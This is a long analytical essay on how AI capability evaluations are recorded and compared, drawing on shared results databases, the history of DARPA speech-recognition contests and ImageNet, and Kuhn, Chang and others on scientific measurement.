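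Converters do most of the copying. A converter for HELM, lm-evaluation-harness or Inspect reads the tool's log, matches each field to one in the common record, and writes a new file. The database's software then checks that the required fields are present and contain the right type of data. This check can detect a word in place of a number, but not an incorrect number, such as a score of 94 that should have been 49.

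In May 2026, Batzner and colleagues counted 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks, 31 source formats and more than 200,000 results. IBM Research later put the number of results at about 230,000 and referred to the 22,000 as "model results" rather than models. The number of distinct models may well be far lower, since different sources spell the same model's name differently.

The database accepts incomplete records. A stricter rule would have excluded most existing results, as the share of records with each field filled in makes clear:

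| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source | 96% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |
| Model size | 3% |

These averages weight each of the 31 formats equally, however many results it supplied. The platform is unknown for 98% of all individual results, which is worrying given the trivia example above.

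Even so, putting results side by side has already been useful. It revealed that "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text, is calculated in several ways. If L is the model's total prediction error on a text, one script calculates e^(L / number of tokens) and another e^(L / number of words). For the same predictions from Llama-2-7B, the first gives 5.47 and the second 8.79. The records also include a case where the effect of changing the harness depended on the model. On the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark, switching from the CORE-Agent harness to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another.

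In the most direct test, Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks, converted their own results and HELM's official ones to the common format, and compared the scores answer by answer. Most scores matched. But on one benchmark, the two runs used different questions despite following the same procedure, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, HELM's official record contained only empty answers from one family of models, all scored as zero, while the new run produced real answers, a few of them correct. On a third, about 92% of the individual scores agreed, which fits ordinary randomness in the models' output.

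This is an example of the third condition, agreement between independent results within a stated error, and it required the file of individual answers. With only the totals, an empty answer and a wrong one look the same. The format also can't recover details that nobody saved, so if the original tester didn't record how the company's servers were set up, a rerun can show that the results differ but not why. Rerunning everything isn't a realistic alternative. IBM estimates that it would cost up to $370,000 for the results in the database, excluding tests of agents, reasoning models or repeated runs, which cost much more.

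The rules for corrections suit a field where researchers often disagree. Nobody can quietly overwrite an accepted record, and maintainers handle errors through explicit corrections and retractions. The database keeps both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, which differ by 15 points, and gives the source of each. This lets readers see the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

### Reports for readers

Few people who need to know whether a model is dangerous will read a database record, so two projects with confusingly similar names try to produce something more readable.

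In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short summary for each model that states which languages and types of input the developer tested, which benchmark supports each claimed ability, how the tester prompted the model, and what outsiders found. When they filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they had to leave the metric blank for 6 of 11 capability results, and the sections for safety tests and outside assessments were empty. They also want every report to name a team that must answer challenges by published deadlines, which would help with the fourth condition more than adding another column of settings.

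The larger project, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and matches up different names for the same thing. Its website flags missing settings and conflicting scores but gives no grades. It has a technical version for researchers and a plain one for policymakers.

Their first audit covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting from the minimal list needed to repeat the test. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and maximum output length from 95.6%. For tests of agents, the evaluation plan and its limits were always missing. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the desired documentation, or about 3 of 28 fields.

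In the 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Part of this gap may come from copying, because a setting described in the text of a long system card can easily get lost when somebody transfers the score from its summary table. So although a blank field is no use to a reader of the database, it doesn't prove that the developer withheld the setting.

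The audit also compared scores from different reporters and flagged differences of more than 5%. It flagged 94 (51.9%) of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric. The share was only 7.2% in a broader count of models and benchmarks with more than one reporter, so the higher figure does not describe reported scores in general.

It's also unclear how many of these differences are real, because the threshold doesn't account for chance. If a model has a 60% chance of success on each of a benchmark's 50 tasks and tries each task once, the standard error of its score is 6.9 points, and that of the difference between two independent runs is √2 × 6.9 ≈ 9.8 points. Two laboratories that did everything identically would get scores more than 5 points apart about 60% of the time. On a benchmark with 5,000 questions, the same gap would almost certainly be real. It would be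 better to compare each difference with its standard error, but to calculate that, whoever reports the scores would have to publish the number of trials and ideally the individual results.

For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark combinations in the audit, only one party reported a score, so no format could have revealed a disagreement.

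## What did common benchmarks do for machine learning?

Shared formats make scores easier to compare, and speech recognition is a good case for checking how much a research field gains from the comparison. Speech researchers began using common tests in the 1980s, after a long period with very little public funding, and most of machine learning later copied them.

### Pierce's complaint

John Pierce was a research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In 1966, a report by a committee he chaired persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969, he attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. According to *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher, the letter did even more damage than the report.

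Pierce compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. More usefully, he complained that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from it. He called such work "an experience, not an experiment". He wanted engineers to wait until the science was ready. Most American companies and universities then left the field or worked on very limited problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary.

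Other AI researchers had an easier time with funders, even though no one was measuring their progress. Koch and Peterson's history *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), based partly on 45 interviews, describes how DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a few elite groups millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Its programme managers often couldn't assess the work themselves, and one way to judge a project was by how nervous the speaker looked. Grantees also avoided embarrassing one another in front of the managers.

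### A contest with a referee

Fred Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, and his speech group there compared algorithms on the same training and test data and scored them automatically, by a rule fixed in advance. The group kept changes to the system that lowered the error rate. Each comparison was an experiment in Pierce's sense, and it didn't require a finished theory of language.

DARPA turned this practice into a public contest. Koch and Peterson credit programme manager Allen Sears with proposing it in 1985, while Liberman gives the main role to Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme there in 1986. The teams built their systems using the same material. Each system then transcribed recordings it had never processed before, and its score was the percentage of words it got right. The winner got the grant, but every team had to share its methods.

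Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of hidden states. The model estimates from examples how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. Linguists had dismissed this approach as "dumb engineering". It won narrowly that year and clearly the next, when five more teams joined.

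People knew the score was crude. Mishearing "not" counted the same as mishearing "the", although it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. But two rounds of counting misheard words mostly settled an argument about rules and statistics that had gone on for years.

This arrangement became known as the common task framework. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, repeat the statistician David Donoho's list of its three elements:

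1. a public training dataset that includes the correct answers
2. a set of enrolled competitors, who all try to find a rule for predicting those answers
3. a scoring referee, to whom they submit their rules.

The referee uses test data that the competitors haven't seen, and this matters for a statistical reason. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish the error on the test set from the expected error on new examples of the same kind. If a test has n examples, the measured error is

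measured error = (error on example 1 + … + error on example n) / n.

A model's measured error on a test set is a good estimate of its expected error if the model doesn't depend on the test examples, the examples are independent draws from the same source, and there are enough of them. For example, if a model gets 10% of 10,000 independent test images wrong, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. But if a program has stored all 10,000 answers, its measured error is zero, and we learn nothing about how it would do on a new image.

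### Why it worked

At first, many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. They put up with the tests partly because they needed the money. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) argues that no other kind of programme could have got funding at the time, at least in America.

The contests let DARPA see slow progress that was hard to see in demonstrations. Suppose a system gets 40% of words wrong and its error rate falls by 7% of its current value each year. After one year the rate is 37.2%, a change that a visitor to the laboratory wouldn't notice. After twenty years it is about 9.4%. These numbers are invented, but Liberman describes a similar history, in which many small improvements accumulated over decades, without any major breakthrough, until speech recognition and machine translation were good enough for many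 uses. Meanwhile, the scores helped to justify steady funding.

Common benchmarks also made it harder for losing teams to explain away a result, because every team had worked on the same task and none had scored its own entry. A team could still argue that word accuracy was the wrong measure, but that objection would have been more convincing if raised before the contest.

The winning methods then spread quickly. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that the field's main conferences had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls that when he first heard Jelinek speak in 1984, he was sure the statistical approach couldn't be useful. About five years later, he began meeting Jelinek often, at DARPA's meetings and elsewhere, and gradually came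 to appreciate the approach. This is only one person's memory, and the conversations may have mattered as much as the scores, though DARPA's programme provided both.

Common tests helped newcomers too, because a team no longer had to define its own task and collect its own data. The idea spread to text retrieval, face recognition and many other problems, and soon researchers didn't need a funder to organise a contest. David Aha, then a graduate student, set up an online collection of datasets that anyone could download. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that dividing a dataset into training and test parts came with a promise that the learning algorithm would use only the training part. Researchers no longer needed an independent evaluator and relied on each other to keep this promise.

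Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, has a name for where this led: frictionless reproducibility. It has three ingredients:

- **Shared data:** anyone can download the dataset.
- **Shared code:** anyone can rerun the whole experiment exactly.
- **Competitive challenges:** a public leaderboard ranks the results on an agreed measure.

When a field has all three, a researcher can read about a result, rerun it within minutes, change one part and see whether the score improves. Someone else can then start from the improved version. Donoho thinks this loop explains how fast AI has progressed recently better than any single invention does, including deep learning. He also thinks fields with only two of the ingredients move more slowly.

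The loop surely helps, but it's hard to say how much of the speed of progress it explains. By Donoho's own rough estimate, the world's computing budget grew 10,000-fold over the same period. With 1990s computers, the field would probably have progressed more slowly, even with excellent research habits.

### Did the scores mean anything?

The best-known benchmark of this period was ImageNet, a contest held from 2010 to 2017 in which a program had to name the object in a photograph. Researchers reused its test images for years. They tried several designs and published the one that scored best, and others then started from that design and did the same. Even if nobody trained a model on the test images, the field could have slowly fitted its designs to them. This breaks the first condition for a trustworthy score, that the model doesn't depend on the test. Yet *The Emerging Science of Machine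 Learning Benchmarks* concludes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran a broad range of existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. On a new test set they built the same way for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, it fell by 3 to 15 points.

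Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that these drops weren't caused by researchers overfitting the old images through reuse of the test set. The models ranked in almost exactly the same order on the new test sets. Stronger evidence is that newer models' leads over older ones grew, since a lead gained by exploiting quirks of the old images should shrink on new ones. For example, suppose an older model scores 70% on the old images and a newer one scores 80%. On the new images they might score 57% and 69%, so the lead grows from 10 points to 12.

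This is strong evidence that the ImageNet ranking reflected real progress on this kind of photograph. It is weaker evidence about benchmarks in general, because the new test set was built the same way as the old one. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge ideas by more than their scores, cites research in which the choice of benchmark affected which method ranked higher more than the methods' own qualities did. It also points out that random variation between training runs can be larger than a reported gain. Both findings are compatible with the ImageNet result. A ranking that holds on new photographs can still change when the task changes.

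### Agreement without a theory

Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarking made the field productive, but they think the field gave up a lot for it. In most sciences, researchers judge a contribution slowly, through peer review and by deciding whether to use it. They weigh its accuracy against things like simplicity, cost and how well it explains the subject. A benchmark replaces most of this with one number. People can then agree on who is ahead without agreeing on what intelligence is, or even on why the leading method works.

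For a while, researchers still valued other qualities alongside accuracy. Early papers often plotted a method's accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which methods learned from little data. Tables that list only the final accuracy gradually replaced these plots, and a method that needed a hundred times more data to reach the same accuracy no longer looked worse.

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. Its design was close to that of LeNet, a network from 1989, and the main difference was size. LeNet had about 10,000 adjustable numbers, and AlexNet had 60 million, which its builders could train because they used graphics chips. Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 and found that work on deep learning took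 off in 2013. The number of papers on other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the growing field shrank.

When publication depends on beating the best existing score, the safest plan for a researcher is to make a small change to the best existing system. The result has been called a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a preprint on the same history, adds that the use of large networks and the reliance on benchmark scores reinforced each other. Large networks got the best scores, and they were so hard to understand that it became difficult to judge them by anything except their scores.

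I think the field did narrow, but Koch and Peterson's own history makes it hard to blame benchmarks for most of it. From 1987 to 2011, researchers used common benchmarks and still worked on decision trees, Bayesian models, support vector machines and neural networks. The field narrowed only when one approach could use large datasets and fast chips much better than the others. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this, and they also put a good part of the blame on the growing power of large technology companies.

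Donoho also replies that a common test doesn't commit a field to one method. For decades before deep learning, competitive challenges took computers from poor to human-level performance at recognizing fingerprints, faces, irises and voices, using a variety of older techniques.

A common test can also help an unpopular method gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and that people began to change their minds only after it achieved striking results on a benchmark they understood. Hidden Markov models had gained acceptance in the same way 25 years earlier.

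But another part of Donoho's argument gives Koch and Peterson some support. He believes that a different, more explainable design could have produced AlexNet's improvement, and that the money might have followed that design instead. If he's right, the industry's choice of technology depended partly on who happened to enter a contest in 2012. Billions of dollars went to the winner, and although the benchmark was fair to the entries it received, it couldn't show how a missing entry would have scored.

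### Who chooses the test?

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, make the more political argument that a popular benchmark gives its designers some control over other people's work. It determines what many researchers work on, because a high score brings citations, funding and trust. Branford and Kraft argue that this control increasingly belongs to large companies, which also build the systems being tested and are best placed to profit from improvements that others discover. They don't accuse most researchers of bad faith, since each decision to use the standard benchmark can be reasonable while the overall effect is to marginalize smaller groups.

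Most popular language-model benchmarks test performance only in English. A team that greatly improves a model's performance in a less widely spoken language may not move up those leaderboards, so its work can look less important than a half-point gain in English.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark built by the research organisation Epoch AI, then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. The two had agreed to keep the partnership secret until the release, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for Meta's Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

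Anyone who dislikes the existing benchmarks can publish another, but Branford and Kraft argue that this doesn't mean people will use it. They also point out that a small laboratory may discover an improvement, but a large one has the computing power and customers to turn it into a product.

That answer is convincing within limits. But the FrontierMath and Llama cases are poor evidence against common benchmarks, because both depart from the common task framework, which has a referee independent of the competitors. Such a referee would have had no secret funding from one of them and could have insisted on testing a single version of Llama 4, so these cases are better arguments for bringing the referee back. The FrontierMath case also doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

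A neutral referee wouldn't fully resolve the wider complaint, because someone still has to choose the tasks. DARPA chose problems with military and commercial uses, and researchers who cared about other questions had to find funding elsewhere. I don't see how any system of common tests could avoid this entirely, but it matters whether the person choosing the tasks also has a model being tested.

### How today's tests differ

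A DARPA contest compared methods on the same training data. Today's leading developers train on different data, most of it secret, and with very different amounts of computing power. When one model beats another, outsiders can't tell whether the winner had a better idea, better data or a bigger budget. DARPA also required every team to share its methods, so the teams that lost in 1988 could study the winning ones. Today, rivals can see a closed model's score without learning which methods produced it. Closed models also interrupt Donoho's loop, because outsiders may be able to rerun the test but can't inspect the system and improve it.

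The companies competing on benchmarks also do much of the scoring. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September system card itself, and it was probably more open about this than it needed to be. DARPA could insist on an independent evaluator because researchers needed its grants, but a company with billions in revenue can fund its next model without an evaluator's approval.

The tasks have changed too. People mostly agree on the correct transcript of a recording, and people who buy speech recognition want accurate transcripts. Raji and colleagues stress that the common task framework was meant for practical, tightly defined problems like this. They object to its use for claims about general abilities, such as "language understanding", because any dataset is a limited selection of tasks, often chosen for convenience. To show how far a benchmark can be from a real need, they cite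 the popular task of classifying irises, which many machine-learning researchers worked on without any apparent effect on botany. An AI agent's work is even harder to define, since there may be many good ways to fix a bug or investigate a security hole, and the tester has to decide which of them count.

The contests were designed to find the best system, while many capability evaluations have to establish whether a model has reached a fixed level of danger. The ImageNet replication is less reassuring for this second purpose. The old images were a good guide to which model was best, but rebuilding the test by the same procedure lowered every model's score by at least 11 points. A shift of that size could easily move a model across a safety threshold.

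## What unifies a research community?

The speech-recognition contests turned a few rival teams into a field where each year's work built on the last. AI developers might do the same for capability evaluation by adopting common tests, but that depends on what holds a research community together. The best-known account of this comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science.

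### From schools to normal science

*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) describes fields that were not yet unified. Before Newton, some writers on optics thought light was particles that bodies give off. Others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third group thought it was an interaction between the medium and something that comes out of the eye. Each school concentrated on the observations that its own theory explained best. Nobody could take a common set of beliefs for granted, so each writer rebuilt the subject from its foundations and argued with the other schools as much as he studied light.

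The study of electricity was in a similar state in the early eighteenth century. Most experimenters read each other's work, yet there were almost as many theories as there were important experimenters. One group treated attraction as fundamental and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic. A third group was mainly interested in conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid. Some of its members therefore tried to bottle it, and in the early 1740s at least two investigators independently invented the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge.

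Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked, and this explanation was the most effective argument for his theory of electricity. The theory couldn't explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but it let electricians stop arguing about the basics, build special equipment and study a few effects in much more detail. Kuhn calls this kind of work normal science, meaning research that builds on a past achievement that a community accepts for the time being as its foundation. He calls the achievement a paradigm.

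Eighteenth-century electrical researchers had the Leyden jar before Franklin explained it, and having the same device didn't unite them. A common harness may not unite AI evaluators either.

### What the members share

Kuhn used "paradigm" loosely, and one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two meanings. In a Postscript written in 1969, Kuhn separated out four main things that members of a scientific community share:

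1. Symbolic generalisations are laws and formulas that members use without argument, such as f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration).
2. Models are ways of picturing the subject, such as gas molecules as tiny billiard balls.
3. Values are ideas about what makes a theory good, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity.
4. Exemplars are concrete solved problems from which members learn what good work looks like.

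Kuhn thought exemplars were the least understood of these. Physics students often read a chapter, feel they understand it, and then can't do the problems at the end. They know that f = ma but not how to apply it. For a falling body, the formula becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), and for a simple pendulum it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²). Students learn to write down the right version by seeing a new problem as similar to one they've already solved.

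Researchers also solve new problems by treating them like ones already solved. Christiaan Huygens worked out how a solid pendulum swings by imagining it as many of Galileo's point-sized pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli later found the speed of water flowing out of a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum.

Kuhn's list of exemplars also includes instruments such as the calorimeter, which measures heat, so it is reasonable to ask whether a harness could be an exemplar too.

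The Postscript also corrects the book by stating that competing schools have paradigms too, and that a field matures when it gets a paradigm that identifies difficult puzzles and gives skilled people clues for solving them.

### An argument for shared instruments

Kuhn's account suggests an argument for common benchmarks and harnesses:

1. A field becomes a cumulative community when its members share exemplars and standards for judging solutions.
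2. Common benchmarks and harnesses supply these.
3. Private evaluation does not.

Therefore, sharing benchmarks and harnesses would help to unify the field of capability evaluation.

The third premise seems the most likely to be true, because a developer that keeps its tasks and harness secret can't offer them to outsiders as examples of good work. Research on alignment, the problem of keeping the goals of very capable AI systems compatible with human values, provides some related evidence. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that mainstream AI research bases its standards on shared public benchmarks, while alignment research has almost no established practice of independent verification. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to make the system fail.

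With zero out of ten, the 95% confidence interval still reaches 27.8%. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample consists of alignment papers rather than developers' capability reports. So the pilot supports the premise only weakly. The audit in which 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations had a score from only one party is more relevant.

Even so, the third premise is too strong. The evaluation staff of a large developer presumably learn from the company's earlier evaluations and come to agree on what counts as a pass. Kuhn thought a scientific community might have about a hundred members, sometimes far fewer, so one company's evaluators could form a community. Private evaluation probably produces several small communities that resemble Kuhn's schools. These communities have less access to each other's work than the early electricians, who could read each other's books.

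### Does measurement need a theory first?

Kuhn's 1961 paper on measurement in physics raises a difficulty for the second premise, although benchmarks seem at first to fit it well. The date-bug task, for example, comes with a working solution and a set of tests, much like a problem at the end of a textbook chapter.

Science textbooks contain tables that put a theory's predictions next to experimental results. *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (Bloor, 2016) reproduces an example Kuhn invented, in which a prediction of 1.414 is next to a measurement of 1.418, and 1.732 is next to 1.725. Kuhn thought such a table mainly taught readers how close two numbers must be before the profession counts them as in "reasonable agreement", though most readers would take it as evidence that the theory is true.

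How closely numbers should match varies a lot between fields. *Kuhn’s ‘5th Law of Thermodynamics’*, by Bokulich and Bocchi, discusses Kuhn's examples, including spectroscopy, where the first six or eight digits should match, and the theoretical study of stellar magnitudes, where a factor of ten was often acceptable.

Bloor compares this standard to money. A profession makes a gap between two numbers reasonable by treating it as reasonable, just as people make a metal disc a coin by treating it as one. The 5% threshold for flagging conflicting scores in the *Evaluation Cards* audit is one such convention. A standard error is less arbitrary because it comes from the data and a statistical model, but people still have to decide how many standard errors count as a disagreement.

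The main difficulty for the second premise is that Kuhn thought scientists had to check an instrument's results against existing theory to know that it works. For example, chemists' measurements of how much of one substance combines with another were inconsistent until John Dalton proposed his atomic theory. If atoms combine in small whole numbers, a given weight of carbon should take up exactly twice as much oxygen in one of its gases as in another. A chemist who got 1.85 times as much now had a reason to suspect the sample or the method. In *Kuhn and Measurement*, Fisher quotes Kuhn's remark that scientists often can't get good numbers "until they know what numbers they should be making nature yield".

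(Kuhn was making a claim about precise measurement. As Bloor points out, he didn't think that all experiments need a theory first.)

A common benchmark can fill in the experimental column of Kuhn's table but not the theory column, because AI evaluation has no equivalent of Dalton's theory. No accepted theory of capability predicts that a model should pass 300 of 500 trials on the date benchmark. When GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in another at the same effort, researchers had no expected value that could have shown one of the harnesses to be faulty.

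Theory isn't always enough to produce agreement, though. Physicists in the 1920s had much better theories than AI evaluators have now, and they still used inconsistent values for the constants of nature. Bokulich and Bocchi describe how Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, searched the literature for measurements and often reprocessed the raw data himself. These were three of the values for the speed of light:

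| Measurement | Speed (km/s) | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, 1927 | 299,796 | ±4 |
| Mercier, 1924 | 299,700 | ±30 |
| Rosa and Dorsey, 1907, as reported | 299,710 | ±30 |
| Rosa and Dorsey, as Birge corrected it | 299,790 | ±10 |

Before Birge's correction, two of the three experiments agreed, but both were wrong. The modern value for the speed of light is about 299,792 km/s. The two experiments used different methods, so even agreement between methods can mislead.

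Birge could also check the physical constants against each other, because formulas connect them and a wrong value for one can produce a contradiction elsewhere. AI evaluators have no such formula connecting a model's scores on programming, biology and puzzle games.

### How Regnault chose a thermometer

The history of thermometers is an awkward case for Kuhn, because scientists found a good instrument before they had a settled theory of what it measured. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang asks how scientists could test thermometers without relying on thermometers.

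A liquid thermometer only shows how far the liquid has expanded. To turn that into a temperature, you need to know how the liquid expands as it gets hotter. But to find that out by experiment, you'd already need to know the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws).

One solution is to mark each thermometer 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, and to divide the space between into equal parts. But thermometers with different liquids then disagree between those two points. NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book give these readings:

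| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

You can't tell from the readings which liquid is right. You could say each one defines its own kind of temperature, or pick one by convention, perhaps the one that gives the simplest laws of heat. If you think temperature is a real property, at most one of the three can be right, but you still don't know which.

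In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to make progress without solving this problem. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed when they differed in details that shouldn't matter. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers could disagree by more than 5°C at high temperatures if their makers had used different kinds of glass. Changing the density of the air inside an air thermometer changed the readings by only about 0.3°C at most, so Regnault preferred the air thermometer.

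This check relies on very little theory. Regnault had to assume that a body has a single temperature at any one time, but he didn't need to know what temperature was. He also didn't prove that the air thermometer was correct. According to NYU's notes on a later chapter, he never established that air expands evenly with temperature, and his comparisons only went up to about 340°C.

William Thomson later defined temperature in terms of thermodynamics. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* recounts how he and James Joule established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the new scale in practice. Kuhn was right that theory can help scientists improve their instruments, but Regnault could tell a better instrument from a worse one without it.

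Sometimes the main support for a measurement standard was its agreement with other standards. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace heat by the shrinkage of clay, and his critics used other methods. Chang, quoted in NYU's notes, judged that each of the critics' standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

### What would be the equivalent for capability tests?

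Regnault compared separate thermometers built to the same design. Running the same 50 date tasks twice would be like reading one thermometer twice. The closest equivalent to his comparison is to have two teams write separate sets of tasks from one specification, which might require bugs in calendar functions, in repositories of a certain size, with at least five hidden tests for each bug. Testers would then run the same models in the same harness on both sets and compare the scores.

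Rebuilding ImageNet was roughly this kind of experiment. Models scored at least 11 points lower on the new images but ranked in nearly the same order. By Regnault's standard, the ImageNet recipe was very good for ranking models but poor at producing absolute scores.

Freiesleben and Zezulka review other image datasets that show the same pattern, including some that weren't copies of ImageNet. When researchers trained six well-known learning algorithms on one of these, ImageNot, the improvements from one algorithm to the next were similar to those on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better but gives much weaker support to claims about how often a model will be wrong on other images, which are the claims a safety threshold needs.

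The check would also need a lot of tasks. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks that fit the specification and, for simplicity, always or never solves any given one. If each team writes n tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n).

With 66 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the standard error is about 8.5 percentage points, so the check would detect only a large difference. Each team would have to write 1,200 tasks to reduce the standard error to 2 points.

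Testers could check harnesses in a similar way, by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as file names or the order of the instructions, and preferring the harness whose scores change least. But a good harness also has to give different scores when models really differ. Steady scores don't show that it does, just as thermometers stuck at 100 would agree with each other without measuring the temperature. Astra's scores in the Provider Adapter harness were steady, but they were all close to the maximum, so their steadiness doesn't make that harness the better instrument.

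It's also harder to decide which details shouldn't matter. Nobody thinks a thermometer's glass is part of the temperature, but OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about whether a model's memory of its own reasoning should count as part of the model. To choose which details to vary, evaluators need a rough idea of what they are trying to measure. Regnault's method is therefore only a partial answer to Kuhn, because evaluators can do without a full theory of capability but still have to agree on what belongs to the model.

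Two sets of tasks can also agree because they share a mistake. In the ImageNet contest, a program got five guesses for each picture and was marked correct if any of them matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". A program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. One that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign fails, although all its guesses are plausible for a dog sitting in a street. Any number of laboratories could apply this rule and get the same scores.

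### Working together without agreeing

According to the first premise, shared exemplars and standards make a field into a cumulative community. But the results it accumulates may not be worth having. Michell, a critic of quantitative psychology, describes psychometrics, the science of mental testing, as a normal science that never properly tested its central assumption that mental attributes are quantities. He argues that the field also disguises this failure, and calls this a pathology of science.

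Many psychologists would reject that diagnosis, but the risk for AI is clear. A rise from 60% to 70% on a benchmark represents the same number of additional tasks as a rise from 70% to 80%, but not necessarily the same increase in ability. If everyone uses the same benchmark, researchers may forget to check whether equal gains in score reflect equal gains in ability.

People can also work together with much less in common than the first premise requires. Kuhn notes that nineteenth-century chemists all used the laws of combining weights that came out of Dalton's theory, though some of them fiercely denied that atoms existed. Similarly, electricians disagreed for years about Robert Symmer's 1759 proposal that electricity was two fluids rather than one. They soon decided that no experiment could settle the question, and both sides kept using what they had learned from Franklin.

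Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989) studied the people who built the collection of a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. The museum's director wanted evidence about how environments shape species. Amateur naturalists wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. They never had to agree on a purpose, because they all handled the same specimens, maps and standard forms. Star and Griesemer call these boundary objects. Each group can use them in its own way, but they stay consistent enough to pass between groups.

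In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison compares theorists, experimenters and instrument builders in physics to peoples who trade with each other despite speaking different languages and valuing the goods differently. In what he calls a trading zone, they develop a simplified common language that is good enough for the exchange. During the Second World War, for example, physicists and engineers worked on radar together without either group having to learn all of the other's subject.

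A common record for AI results could be a boundary object like the museum's forms. A regulator could look up whether anyone other than the developer had tested a model, a company could compare prices and scores, and a researcher could study the individual answers. They would not need to agree on what makes an evaluation good. But they would have to fill in the forms, and many existing records lack the basic settings.

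The common language is less developed. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, note that developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while companies that buy AI use the same term for tests of whether a system can automate a task. The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks. Groups that use the same word differently may not notice the problem until they disagree about a result.

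The first premise describes only one way for a field to become cumulative. Evaluators could cooperate by using shared formats and some shared tools, even if they never had the same exemplars.

### Are there already six schools?

Burden and colleagues surveyed more than 125 papers on AI evaluation and sorted them into six styles. The date bug shows how these differ:

| Style | Share of papers | A question it might ask about date bugs |
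|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 57% | Which model fixes the most bugs? |
| Exploratory | 14% | Does the model fail because it doesn't understand leap years? |
| Construct-oriented | 12% | How does success fall as bugs get harder, and what underlying ability would explain this? |
| Evals | 10% | Can a hostile user get the model to add a dangerous bug? |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | 7.9% | Under what conditions can we guarantee a low enough failure rate? |
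| Real-world impact | 3.2% | Do programmers fix bugs faster with the model's help? |

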